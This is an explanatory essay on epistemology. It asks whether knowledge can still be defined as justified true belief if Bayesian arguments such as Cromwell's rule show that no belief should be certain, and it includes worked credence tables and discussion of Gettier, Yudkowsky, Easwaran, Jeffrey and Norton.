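# Can knowledge be justified true belief if no belief is certain?

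## What does it mean to call knowledge justified true belief?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. One of its best-known definitions is that knowledge is belief that is both true and justified. Philosophers shorten this to JTB, for "justified true belief". The definition covers knowing that something is the case, such as knowing that a shop is open, but not knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. Textbooks often call it the traditional view of knowledge, although historians now doubt that many philosophers held it before the 1940s.

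The definition of knowledge as justified true belief faces two well-known objections. The first comes from Bayesians, who describe a rational person's opinions as degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability. Many of them hold that almost none of these degrees should reach the maximum. If they are right, it is unclear what "belief" means in the definition. The second goes back to a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck. Most philosophers deny that such people have knowledge. The two objections are related, because a justified belief can be true by this kind of luck only if its justification leaves room for error.

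### The three conditions

Norman Malcolm, a philosopher at Cornell, published an example in 1952 that shows what each condition is for. Verhaegh (2025) gives the example a central place in *Justified True Belief*, a history of the definition. In Malcolm's example, some friends are planning a walk, and one suggests a nearby gorge. Another wants to walk beside a stream and objects that the gorge is probably dry at this time of year. The first insists that it won't be dry.

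Suppose she admits that she has no particular reason for thinking so, and the friends arrive to find a stream. She was right, but nobody would say that she had known. If instead she had reasoned that it rained three days ago, and that water usually flows in the gorge for at least that long after rain, her friends would be inclined to say that she knew. The justification condition keeps lucky guesses like the first from counting as knowledge. Now suppose that she saw plenty of water in the gorge that same morning, but the friends find it dry. She had an excellent reason for her belief, but she did not know that there would be water, because the belief was false and so failed the truth condition.

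According to the definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The "if and only if" means that each condition is necessary for knowledge and that the three together are enough.

Philosophers disputed from the start how strong the belief must be. Malcolm added a variant in which the speaker cites the rain but says she doesn't feel absolutely sure, and he denied that she knows. He concluded that knowledge requires confidence. The Oxford philosopher A. D. Woozley replied that Malcolm had confused knowing with claiming to know. An excellent student may be nervous about an exam and very unsure of her answers, but an examiner who finds them all correct will still credit her with knowledge. Most later epistemologists have required outright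 belief, which means taking the proposition to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outright belief requires more than fairly high confidence and is closer to having settled the question.

"Justified" can also mislead, because a belief can be justified without anyone having tried to justify it. Few people have ever tried to justify their belief that five plus five is ten, but they know it because the belief has adequate support. It also matters that the belief is based on that support. A walker who has heard about the rain, but expects water because her horoscope promised it, has a good reason for her belief but doesn't base her belief on it. Epistemologists say that she has propositional justification (there is good reason for her to believe the proposition) without doxastic justification (her belief is not properly based on such a reason), and they usually read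 JTB as requiring the doxastic kind. They disagree about where the support comes from. Evidentialists consider only the person's evidence, while reliabilists ask whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true ones. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) assumed that a justified belief can be false, as the belief about the dry gorge was, and that a person who deduces something from a justified belief, and accepts it for that reason, is justified in believing it too.

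Hájek and Lin (2017) point out in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* that the phrase "justified true belief" is odd. "Joe's belief" can refer to what Joe believes, the content, or to Joe's believing it, the attitude. Contents are true or false, while attitudes are justified or unjustified, so no single sense of "belief" suits both adjectives. The full definition avoids this problem because it applies "true" to P and "justified" to S's believing P. But the two senses are easy to confuse, and the confusion becomes more serious once degrees of confidence replace belief.

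### Belief as a matter of degree

Titelbaum's draft textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* motivates the move to degrees of belief with a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes every time she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. When she reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she grows less confident about fusion but still believes it is viable. A list of her beliefs would show neither that she is more confident in her brakes than in fusion nor that her confidence in fusion has fallen.

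A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti interpreted this number in terms of betting. In his model, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, someone who regards 80 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if P is true has credence 0.8 in P.

Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the rules of probability. Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true, no possibility may receive a negative credence, the credences must add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates a standard argument for these rules with a person who has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. Given her credences, she should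 accept a price of $75 for a bet that pays $100 if A is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not A is true. Some Bayesians don't like to base a rule about opinions on a loss of money. They argue instead that, for any credences that break the rules, there are others that would be closer to the truth whatever happens.

Conditional probability measures how likely one proposition is on the supposition that another is true. For a hypothesis H and evidence E with a probability above zero,

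P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Conditionalization is the rule that when one learns E and nothing else, one's new credence in H should equal one's old credence in H given E. In the earlier gorge example, a walker divides her confidence among four possibilities before she learns that it rained three days ago.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and water in the gorge | 0.45 | 0.90 |
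| Rain, and a dry gorge | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| No rain, and water in the gorge | 0.15 | 0 |
| No rain, and a dry gorge | 0.35 | 0 |

Her credence in water was 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. When she learns of the rain, she rules out the two possibilities without rain. Her credences in the remaining possibilities total 0.50, so she doubles them to make them sum to 1 again. Her credence in water is now 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The rule redistributes the credence she had in the excluded possibilities but keeps the ratio between the remaining ones, so water with rain is still nine times as likely as a dry gorge with rain.

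Her credence in the rain has meanwhile gone from 0.50 to 1. Conditionalization in this simple form treats whatever one learns as certain, which is a problem for anyone who thinks no belief is certain. The result also depends on her starting credences. Another walker with different ones could follow every rule and expect a dry gorge, and Bayesians disagree about whether any further rule limits which credences one may start with. So following the rules may not be enough to make an opinion justified.

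The table doesn't show whether the walker with credence 0.90 believes that there is water in the gorge. On the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, she does if 0.90 is above some cut-off. Hájek and Lin suggest that outright belief and credence may differ in more than strength. Someone who believes that St. Louis is in Missouri represents the world as being a certain way. Someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain in St. Louis tomorrow arguably doesn't represent the world as being any way at all, since there is no "0.7 way" for tomorrow's weather to be. Such a credence can be more or less accurate, depending on its distance from the truth, but it cannot be true. So if JTB is restated with credences, "true" has to describe the proposition, not the degree of confidence.

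This contrast reflects two traditions that long had little to do with each other. Traditional epistemologists ask what human beings know, from what sources, and how they could answer a sceptic. Bayesians ask how the credences of an ideally rational agent fit together and how they should change, and they speak of rationality far more often than of justification. Relations between the two groups have not always been cordial. Richard Jeffrey, a leading Bayesian, was inclined to think that Frank Ramsey, an early theorist of degrees of belief, had "sucked the marrow out of" the ordinary notion of belief and put a graded one in its place, while Terence Horgan, a critic of the Bayesians, has compared their epistemology to alchemy. Hájek and Lin think the two traditions can be brought together, possibly through the Bayesian theory of confirmation, which measures how far evidence supports a hypothesis.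 But this can serve as a theory of degrees of justification only if justification is a matter of evidence, so a Bayesian who takes this route needs an argument against reliabilism, and very few have given one.

### Four things called certainty

The claim that no belief is certain can mean several things, depending on what "certain" means. Sometimes the word describes a feeling of conviction. A man may feel certain that it is raining in Paris when he has no reason to think so and the sky there is clear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this feeling is hard to measure, because people are certain that two and two make four even when they are not thinking about it and feel nothing in particular, and because it is doubtful that conviction has an upper limit.

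Bayesians define certainty exactly, as credence 1. On the betting model, a person with credence 1 in a proposition would accept any bet on it that offers some gain, however bad the loss if she is wrong, and very few ordinary beliefs meet that standard.

In another sense, a proposition is certain for someone when her evidence guarantees that it is true, meaning she could not have that evidence if the proposition were false. This kind of certainty depends on her evidence, not her state of mind. For example, having seen water in the gorge this morning does not guarantee that there is water there now.

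People sometimes say "certain" when they mean only "true", as when someone says after a walk that it turned out to be certain that the gorge had water. A claim can be true even if nobody is convinced of it or has evidence for it. Even a necessary truth can be doubtful to a particular person. If a mathematical conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, but a mathematician can still have good reason to doubt it.

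A belief can be certain in some of these ways and not in others. The woman who saw the water this morning may feel no doubt that there is water in the gorge. But she hesitates when asked to stake her life on it, so her credence is below 1. Her evidence is also compatible with the gorge being dry, even though there is water in it.

Fallibilists and infallibilists disagree about whether she knows. Fallibilism is the view that one can know something on evidence that does not guarantee its truth, or that one can know P even though the probability of P on one's evidence is below 1. It does not imply that anyone can know a falsehood, because knowledge still requires truth. Everyday speech seems to favour fallibilism, since people often claim to know things on such evidence, as Brown (2018) observes in *Fallibilism*. Infallibilism is the view that knowledge excludes any possibility of error. Its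 defenders differ considerably over which possibilities must be excluded and what excludes them. Dutant (2016), in *How to be an Infallibilist*, takes knowledge to be belief that could not be mistaken, and holds that one should believe something with certainty, taking it for granted without reservation, if and only if one knows it.

### How traditional the definition is

The historical evidence is against the idea that JTB is an old, neutral definition that both sides of this quarrel inherited. Laurence BonJour wrote in a textbook, quoted in Turri's *In Gettier's wake*, that virtually all philosophers seriously concerned with knowledge took some version of JTB for granted from Descartes until the middle of the twentieth century. But Verhaegh examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge at all. When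 Woozley described "the traditional view" in 1949, he meant almost the opposite of JTB, that knowledge and belief are different in kind. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson had held that a man who knows a thing "does not believe at all what he knows". Scholars of the period read Plato the same way, and some of them began to find something like JTB in his dialogues only in the mid-1950s.

The definition took shape in British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. A. J. Ayer proposed a version in a 1947 lecture, with good evidence in place of justification, and Woozley and Malcolm came close to it soon afterwards. In *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, Dutant (2015) compares two encyclopedias to date when JTB came to be called the traditional view. In 1960 Gilbert Ryle, in his entry on epistemology, still credited the tradition with the view that knowledge is an infallible state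 of mind. By 1967 Anthony Quinton, in his entry on knowledge, called JTB traditional and reported that Gettier, a former student of Malcolm's, had refuted it.

Dutant goes further and suggests that nearly all Western philosophers before about 1950 were infallibilists, who held that knowledge is belief with a mark that only true beliefs can have and that an attentive person can always recognize. Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas are the model. Dutant admits that this hypothesis is broad, and it fits badly with Cook Wilson, who did not think that knowledge was any sort of belief. There is much better support for the more modest conclusion that JTB departed from an older way of thinking that tied knowledge to the impossibility of error. Ayer set his account against what he called the "quest for certainty", and he and Malcolm wanted to avoid the sceptical results of the older view.

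Definitions of knowledge as justified true belief did not abandon certainty altogether. Of those Gettier collected, Roderick Chisholm's required that a person accept the proposition on adequate evidence, whereas Ayer's required her to be sure of it and to have the right to be sure. Epistemologists have mostly treated "accepts", "believes" and "is sure" as interchangeable here, but the terms differ in meaning if confidence comes in degrees.

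If "belief" in the definition means certainty, or credence 1, and no belief ought to be certain, then nobody whose confidence is reasonable knows anything. On this reading, the walker who reasoned from the rain to a credence of 0.90 did not know that there was water in the gorge, and neither did her friend who saw it that morning. If "belief" means something less than certainty, defenders of JTB must say what credence is enough, and why 0.90 should be enough when 0.89 is not, or 0.99 when 0.98 is not. Luck is also a problem for JTB. Suppose that the rainwater had drained away overnight, and that a burst main upstream had refilled the gorge by the time the friends arrived. The walker would have believed truly, and for a good reason, that there was water there, but few people would say that she knew it.

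## Why do many Bayesians say that no belief should reach probability one?

Statisticians call the ban on certainty Cromwell's rule. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states that nobody should give an event probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true, or probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false. Lindley wanted people to leave "a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese" (quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*), because someone who gives an idea probability 0 will not respond to any evidence for it.

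Philosophers call much the same idea regularity, the requirement that only impossibilities receive credence 0 and therefore only necessary truths receive credence 1. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony argued for it in 1955 under the name "strict coherence", and David Lewis and Brian Skyrms took it up in 1980. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek sums up its appeal with the slogan "If it can happen, then it has a chance of happening", although he thinks the requirement fails.

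Both rules make an exception for logic, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, does not. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* he proposes no longer counting 0 and 1 as probabilities, much as mathematicians do not count infinity as an integer. The arguments for these positions overlap, but some support only the weaker rules.

### Certainty that no evidence can remove

Suppose a walker has credence 1 that there is water in the gorge, and a ranger then reports that it is dry. Since her credence in a dry gorge was 0, her credence in "the gorge is dry and the ranger says so" was 0 as well. All her credence in the ranger's making such a report therefore lay in the possibility that he makes it and is wrong. In general, if P(H) = 1 and P(E) is above zero, then P(H and E) = P(E), and

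P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 1.

She ends as certain of the water as she began, and a second ranger or a photograph won't change that. A friend whose credence in water is 0.999999, which is odds of 999,999 to 1, starts out almost as confident but can still learn that she is wrong. Two independent reports that are each a thousand times more likely if the gorge is dry than if it isn't would divide her odds by a million, lowering her credence to about 0.5.

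Lewis objected that a person with credence 0 in something possible would "stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that this follows only for evidence with a probability above zero. The ratio formula is undefined when P(E) is 0, but other mathematical theories of conditional probability cover such cases. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, develops one that goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, and shows that a person who conditionalizes on something she had given probability 0 can lose a certainty. Her conditional credences then have to be an extra part of her state of mind, because her other credences no longer settle what she should think in such a case. Rescorla considers this a small drawback.

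The reply shows that certainty need not be permanent. It helps less in the ranger's case, because the walker surely gave some positive credence to the possibility that he would report mistakenly. The earlier derivation still holds for evidence that she gave some positive credence, so she must keep explaining away every such report. Most evidence against ordinary beliefs is of this kind, so the objection to being certain of them still stands.

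### Betting at any odds

A person with credence c in a claim who risks L dollars to gain G dollars by betting on it can expect to make cG − (1 − c)L dollars. If c is 0.9999, the bet is worth taking only when the possible loss is less than 9,999 times the possible gain. If c is 1, the bet is worth taking however large the possible loss, even if it means risking a house to gain a cent. Few people would take that bet on whether there is water in a gorge. Philosophers who defend credence 1 in ordinary beliefs, as Daniel Greco does, therefore have to deny or weaken the link between credence and betting.

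In Timothy Williamson's more dramatic example, someone with credence 1 in a proposition should accept a penny in return for being tortured if it is false. Easwaran answers that the same reasoning would also rule out credences a tiny fraction below 1, and that people may refuse such bets because they are averse to terrible losses, even if their doubt hasn't increased. He recommends testing intuitions with moderate losses. That is fair, but the gorge belief fails this test too. Risking $100 to gain a cent makes sense only for someone who thinks a belief like this one would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times, and gorges run dry more often than that.

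Kemeny and Shimony's argument does not depend on large stakes. Someone with credence 1 that there is water should regard $100 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if there is. If she buys it, she breaks even if there is water and loses $100 if there isn't, so she risks a loss with no chance of gain. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) extends the argument to people who do not have credence 1 in either proposition they bet on. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that it rained and credence 0.5 that it rained heavily, which leaves no credence for light rain. She will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rained, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rained heavily. She breaks even if it stayed dry or rained heavily, and loses £10 if it rained lightly. A more general theorem in the same paper shows that whenever someone's credences cannot form part of a regular set, some collection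 of bets exposes them to loss without any chance of gain.

This is a milder fault than the sure loss in the usual Dutch book argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how bad it is. Easwaran thinks the argument fails because it relies on bets at exactly the fair price. We can say that a person should accept any bet priced in her favour without saying what she should do when the price is exactly fair. The usual argument for the probability rules still works after this change, since a bookmaker who can extract a sure $5 can afford to give up a cent on each bet, but the argument for regularity fails because the cent gives the bettor a possible gain. So this argument only weakly supports a general ban on credence 1, though the simpler point about the house and the cent still counts against being certain of the gorge.

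### Infinite log odds

Yudkowsky's best-known argument uses another way of writing probabilities. A probability P corresponds to odds of P / (1 − P), so 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. Odds make conditionalization easy, because one only has to multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

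Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended expressing the odds in decibels, as ten times their base-10 logarithm.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds in decibels (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 to 9,999 | −40 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 20 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 40 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 to 1 | 50 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

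In Yudkowsky's example, a proposition has a prior probability of 0.0001, and the evidence is 100 times more likely if the proposition is true than if it is false. The prior is −40 decibels and the evidence adds 20, so the result is −20 decibels, a probability of about 0.01. The distance between two probabilities on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels, while going from 0.502 to 0.503 takes less than 0.02, although the second step looks larger in probabilities. Because probability 1 is infinitely far from every other point on the scale, no finite amount of evidence can raise a belief to it.

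The choice of scale alone cannot establish this. Anyone can convert odds back into probabilities without losing anything, and on the ordinary scale 1 is just an endpoint. The argument also requires every piece of evidence to have a finite likelihood ratio. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* includes a condition of this sort, limiting the claim to a finite number of observations with finite probabilities. Evidence that could not occur if H were false would have an infinite ratio and would take a person to probability 1 in one step. So the log-odds argument depends on whether anyone ever has such evidence. Nobody has it for the gorge, because hallucinations, lies and faulty memories could produce the same reports and apparent sightings.

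### Mistakes in arithmetic

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky argues that even mathematical beliefs are uncertain. He guesses that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but he came to believe it on evidence that he could have hallucinated or misremembered.

Yudkowsky shows how demanding a high credence is by translating it into an error rate. Someone with credence 0.9999 in a statement implies that she could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky allows that 2 + 2 = 4 may meet this standard, but doubts that "53 is a prime number" does. At 0.999999, she would have to make a million such statements with about one error, which would take about a year at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. The test is somewhat unfair, since anybody reciting a million statements would get tired and careless, and her error rate by the end tells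 us little about one short calculation that she has checked three times. A careful person may be justified in having a credence above 0.9999 that 53 is prime. But this objection only supports adding more nines, and a credence with any finite number of nines is still below 1.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Scott Alexander argues that our confidence in a conclusion should account for the chance that the argument for it is wrong. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a chance of winning greater than 999,999,999 in a billion. Alexander would be much less confident than that, because the model could be wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that the model is worthless, and the race is even in that case, the incumbent's chance is about 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.9995. Almost all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the model is worthless.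 Similarly, a proof's conclusion follows with certainty if every step is right, but the person checking the steps can make a mistake.

### Where the theory itself uses 0 and 1

The probability axioms give 1 to the whole set of possibilities, and so to every logical truth, such as "either there is water in the gorge or there isn't". Yudkowsky sees that this conflicts with his proposal that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. He observes that a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, so the six faces are not really all the possibilities. Adding a symbol for everything one hasn't thought of would make the total 1, but he would rather have a theory without such a symbol, and he admits that probability theorists would have to prove many of their theorems again. Until somebody provides that theory, his claim is a hope about future mathematics, because 0 and 1 are probabilities in the existing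 mathematics.

Doubt about logic also causes a problem within the existing theory. Suppose we count "53 is prime" as a logical truth, and someone has credence 0.9999 in it. She should be willing to sell for $99.99 a bet that pays $100 if 53 is prime, and she is then sure to lose a cent. Yet Bayesians have good reasons to want to allow such credences. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he rightly became more confident in the theory without any new observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard Bayesian explanation is that he learned a logical fact, which requires that his earlier credence in it was below 1. Bas van Fraassen argues that this explanation contradicts the probability axioms, given some weak assumptions. Bayesians often answer that the axioms describe an ideal reasoner who makes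 no logical mistakes. That would explain why a human being should be less than certain that 53 is prime, but it doesn't settle how much less.

None of this helps anyone who wants to be certain about the gorge. Someone can be sure that there either is or isn't water there without being sure of anything about the gorge in particular. Nor does it help that P(X | X) is always 1, because the formula divides P(X) by itself. This means only that X is true if X is true, which the walker can accept while thinking X very unlikely.

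Infinite sets of possibilities cause a different problem. Easwaran imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and asks for the probability that its exact centre lands on the vertical line through the middle. A strip around the line with a hundredth of the board's width has probability 1/100, a strip with a millionth has probability 1/1,000,000, and the line lies inside every such strip. Its probability is therefore smaller than every positive number, so it must be 0, even though the dart could land there. Likewise, the probability that a fair coin lands heads on all of infinitely many tosses is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it is also 0, and every other particular sequence has the same probability.

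Lewis and Skyrms tried to save regularity by giving such outcomes infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Easwaran objects that infinitesimals create distinctions between credences that don't correspond to anything in anyone's mind. He prefers to give the dart's hitting the line credence 0 and to use conditional credences to distinguish it from a contradiction. Given that one or the other is true, the credence that the dart hit the line is 1, and the credence that the contradiction is true is 0. So a person can think the dart is more likely to hit the line than the contradiction is to be true, even though both have credence 0.

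If Easwaran is right, regularity is false as a general principle, and having credence 1 does not always mean ruling out error. Someone can have credence 1 that the dart will miss the line and still admit that it might not. But these examples depend on infinitely precise positions or endless sequences. The gorge example does not, because a week without rain is enough to leave the gorge dry, and such a week has an ordinary positive probability.

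### Learning without becoming certain

A Bayesian who accepts regularity faces a problem within Bayesianism itself, because conditionalization leaves people certain of whatever they learn, as it left the walker certain of the rain. Rescorla describes a scientist who conditionalizes on the result of her experiment and later discovers that her assistant misread the instrument. If no ordinary fact deserves credence 1, she should not have conditionalized on the result.

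One way out is to conditionalize on something safer, such as the fact that the instrument seemed to show a particular number. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that something of this kind had to be certain for anything else to be probable. Richard Jeffrey disagreed. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey (1983) wrote that the senses "are not telegraph lines" sending us sentences to condition on, and that much of the time we can't formulate any sentence that captures what we have learned. Bogen (2017), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, observes that Jeffrey showed how to revise probabilities on evidence that is itself uncertain, which C. I. Lewis had thought impossible. Jeffrey had reason not to worry about giving up certainty in evidence, because he had argued in *Probable knowledge* (reprinted 2016) that belief can play the role philosophers give to knowledge.

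Jeffrey's rule, now usually called Jeffrey conditionalization, starts with a list of possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience changes a person's credences in these directly, without necessarily raising any of them to 1. Her new credence in any other proposition H is

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + P_old(H | E₂) × P_new(E₂) + …

Suppose a woman finds a cloth in a dim hallway and wonders whether it is her sister's scarf. Before looking closely, she has credence 0.3 that it is green. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it is her sister's if it is green, and 0.1 if it isn't. She looks, and in the poor light her credence that it is green rises to 0.7.

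| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Green, and her sister's | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Green, and someone else's | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Not green, and her sister's | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Not green, and someone else's | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Her credence that it is her sister's scarf has risen from 0.31 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59. Within the green possibilities, the odds that it is her sister's are still 4 to 1, and the odds within the others haven't changed either. If she had been able to conditionalize on the cloth's being green, her credence that it is her sister's would have risen to 0.80, and her credence in green would have stayed at 1 from then on. As things are, she can take the cloth to a window, see that it looks blue, and lower her credence in green to 0.05. Jeffrey's rule then lowers her credence that it is her sister's to 0.135. When the new credence in one of the possibilities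 is 1, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary conditionalization.

The rule applies if the person judges that her credences conditional on each possibility should stay the same (Diaconis and Zabell 1982). If the woman also noticed a tear like the one in her sister's scarf, looking would have changed her conditional credence of 0.8, and she would need a finer list of possibilities that included the tear. Beliefs about the lighting cause a related difficulty, which has led some philosophers to think the rule is incompatible with the view that evidence tests beliefs together rather than individually. Rescorla raises the practical worry that scientists use ordinary conditionalization everywhere and nobody knows what they would lose by replacing it.

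The more serious gap for the definition of knowledge is that Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.7 as given. The woman could have come away from the same glance with a credence of 0.2 or 0.95, and the rule would have worked equally well. She can use it to fit her other opinions to her new opinion about the colour, but not to judge whether the light in the hallway justified that new opinion.

### Being uncertain that nothing is certain

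Someone who claims to be certain that nothing is certain contradicts herself. A Bayesian can avoid this by having credence 0.99 that no belief deserves credence 1, since that credence is itself below 1. The remaining 0.01 is her credence that the rule has an exception somewhere, not the share of beliefs that are certain. Yudkowsky gives this kind of answer in *Infinite Certainty*, where he says he isn't absolutely sure of his own position and quotes Rafal Smigrodski: "I am not totally sure I have to be always unsure."

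There may well be exceptions. A person's belief that she exists cannot be false while she has it, and Easwaran suggests that perhaps nobody could ever learn "I do not exist". Logical truths may also be exceptions. If Yudkowsky's unrestricted ban on probability one were itself a truth of logic, the probability axioms would require credence 1 in it, so anyone who followed the axioms would break the ban. Cromwell's rule, Lindley's version, avoids this problem. If logic can prove the rule, the rule allows people to be certain of it, and if logic can't, they should give it a credence a little below 1, like their credence that the moon is not made of green cheese.

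## Does the truth condition require anyone to be certain?

If hardly any belief deserves credence 1, it can seem that nobody can ever tell which beliefs meet the truth condition of JTB. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, presses this objection in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026). He describes a visitor to a town square who sees that the tower clock reads noon, then notices that a clock in a shop window does too. But a single master clock might control every clock in the square, and engineers might have set them all to noon during maintenance. Each further check only adds more evidence of the same fallible kind, and the visitor has no narrator to announce the real time, as there is in philosophers' stories.

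The objection can be put as a dilemma. If good evidence is enough to establish that a belief is true, the truth condition adds nothing to the justification condition, which already asks for good evidence. If something more than evidence is needed, nobody can supply it, so nobody can apply the definition. Norton illustrates the second possibility with a parable in an earlier draft, *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025). A ruler builds a Library of Truth and posts a guard at the door to turn away any work whose truth is not assured. A year later the library is empty. The ruler's scholars have secretly filled another library with whatever is well justified, and it serves their descendants for generations.

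### Truth and certainty

The usual answer is no, because the truth condition is about the world. For someone to know that there is water in the gorge, there has to be water in the gorge. Neither the person who knows this nor anyone who says that she does has to give it probability 1.

Yudkowsky and other writers on rationality compare a person's beliefs to a map and the world to the territory it depicts. Uncertainty is a feature of the map. If the map is smudged where it should show a gorge, the gorge itself still either has water in it or doesn't. A belief is true if it matches the territory, so it can be true even if the person who holds it isn't certain of it.

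On the JTB account, "I know x is true" means that x is true and I believe it with justification. This says more than that x is probable, because it is wrong if x is false, but it does so without implying that x has a probability of 100 per cent. Richard Carrier, a historian who also writes on philosophy, leaves out this reading in a blog post. He argues that the sentence means either that x is probably true or that x has a probability of 100 per cent, which he says nobody ever knows of anything except immediate experience.

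The word "must" encourages the confusion. "If she knows that there is water, there must be water" is correct, but the "must" applies to the whole sentence. It means that nobody could know there was water without there being any. It does not mean that, when she knows, the water is guaranteed. The same distinction is clear in probabilities. Where p is any proposition that someone might know,

P(p | she knows p) = 1,

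and this holds whether the probability of p itself is 0.9 or 0.2. So probability 1 does appear in the truth condition, but only on the supposition that she knows.

Doctors define malaria as infection with a particular kind of parasite, and they can apply that definition even though the blood tests they use to diagnose it are sometimes wrong. Redefining malaria as a positive test would not help, because then no positive test could be mistaken. JTB is likewise a definition of what has to be the case for someone to know something, and we use ordinary evidence to judge whether it is the case.

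This also answers the dilemma. The truth condition adds something to justification because it rules out well-supported false beliefs, such as the woman's belief that there is water in a gorge that has dried up since she saw it that morning. It also doesn't require her to do anything impossible, because it requires only that her belief be true, not that she take any action.

### The probability that someone knows

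If it is uncertain whether p is true, it is also uncertain whether anyone knows p. Suppose a man wonders whether his sister, who is setting off for the gorge, knows that there is water in it. On JTB she knows if there is water and she has a justified belief that there is. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(she knows p) = P(p) × P(she has a justified belief in p | p).

His credence that there is water in the gorge is 0.9. She usually looks up the recent rainfall before she goes, but sometimes she just guesses, so he thinks that if there is water, there is a 0.8 chance that she justifiably believes there is. He thinks that if the gorge is dry, there is still a 0.5 chance that she justifiably believes there is water, because the rainfall figures could be misleading.

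| Possibility | His credence |
|---|---|
| Water, and she justifiably believes in it | 0.72 |
| Water, and she doesn't justifiably believe in it | 0.18 |
| Dry, but she justifiably believes there is water | 0.05 |
| Dry, and she doesn't justifiably believe there is water | 0.05 |

If knowledge is justified true belief, she knows only in the case in the top row, so his credence that she knows should be 0.72. If knowledge requires something more, as Gettier cases suggest, his credence should be at most 0.72.

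A claim to knowledge can be as probable as what is supposedly known, but no more probable. If he were sure that she would have a justified belief whenever there was water, the second factor would be 1, and his credence that she knows would be 0.9, the same as his credence that there is water.

A ranger with credence 0.99 that there is water in the gorge, and the same opinion of the sister's habits, should have credence of about 0.79 that she knows. The two men disagree about how likely it is that she knows, but this doesn't make her knowledge relative to them, any more than different forecasts make the weather relative to forecasters. If the ranger then finds the gorge dry, both men should lower their credence that she knows to 0. Nothing about her has changed, but whether she knows depends partly on whether there is water in the gorge.

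### Norton's case for dropping truth

Norton recognizes that a belief can meet the JTB definition without anyone being certain of it, but he objects that such a definition is useless. He starts from what he calls small-e empiricism, the view that experience is our only source of support for contingent propositions, those that could have been false. We have to infer most of these propositions from experience by induction, and an inductive inference by definition leaves open the possibility that its conclusion is false. So nobody is ever absolutely assured that a contingent proposition is true. Norton calls this the opacity of truth.

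Norton also argues that if anything contingent is knowledge, the results of our best science are. An adequate definition must therefore let us say which particular results we know, not just that we know some of them. He thinks that justified true belief fails this test, and he would accept either of two replacements. One defines knowledge as belief with strong inductive support from experience, whether or not it is true. The other leaves "knowledge" as an informal word and builds epistemology on strong support alone. He thinks we lose nothing by either change, since well-supported beliefs are all we ever had, and he sees a further advantage in no longer having to worry about Gettier cases.

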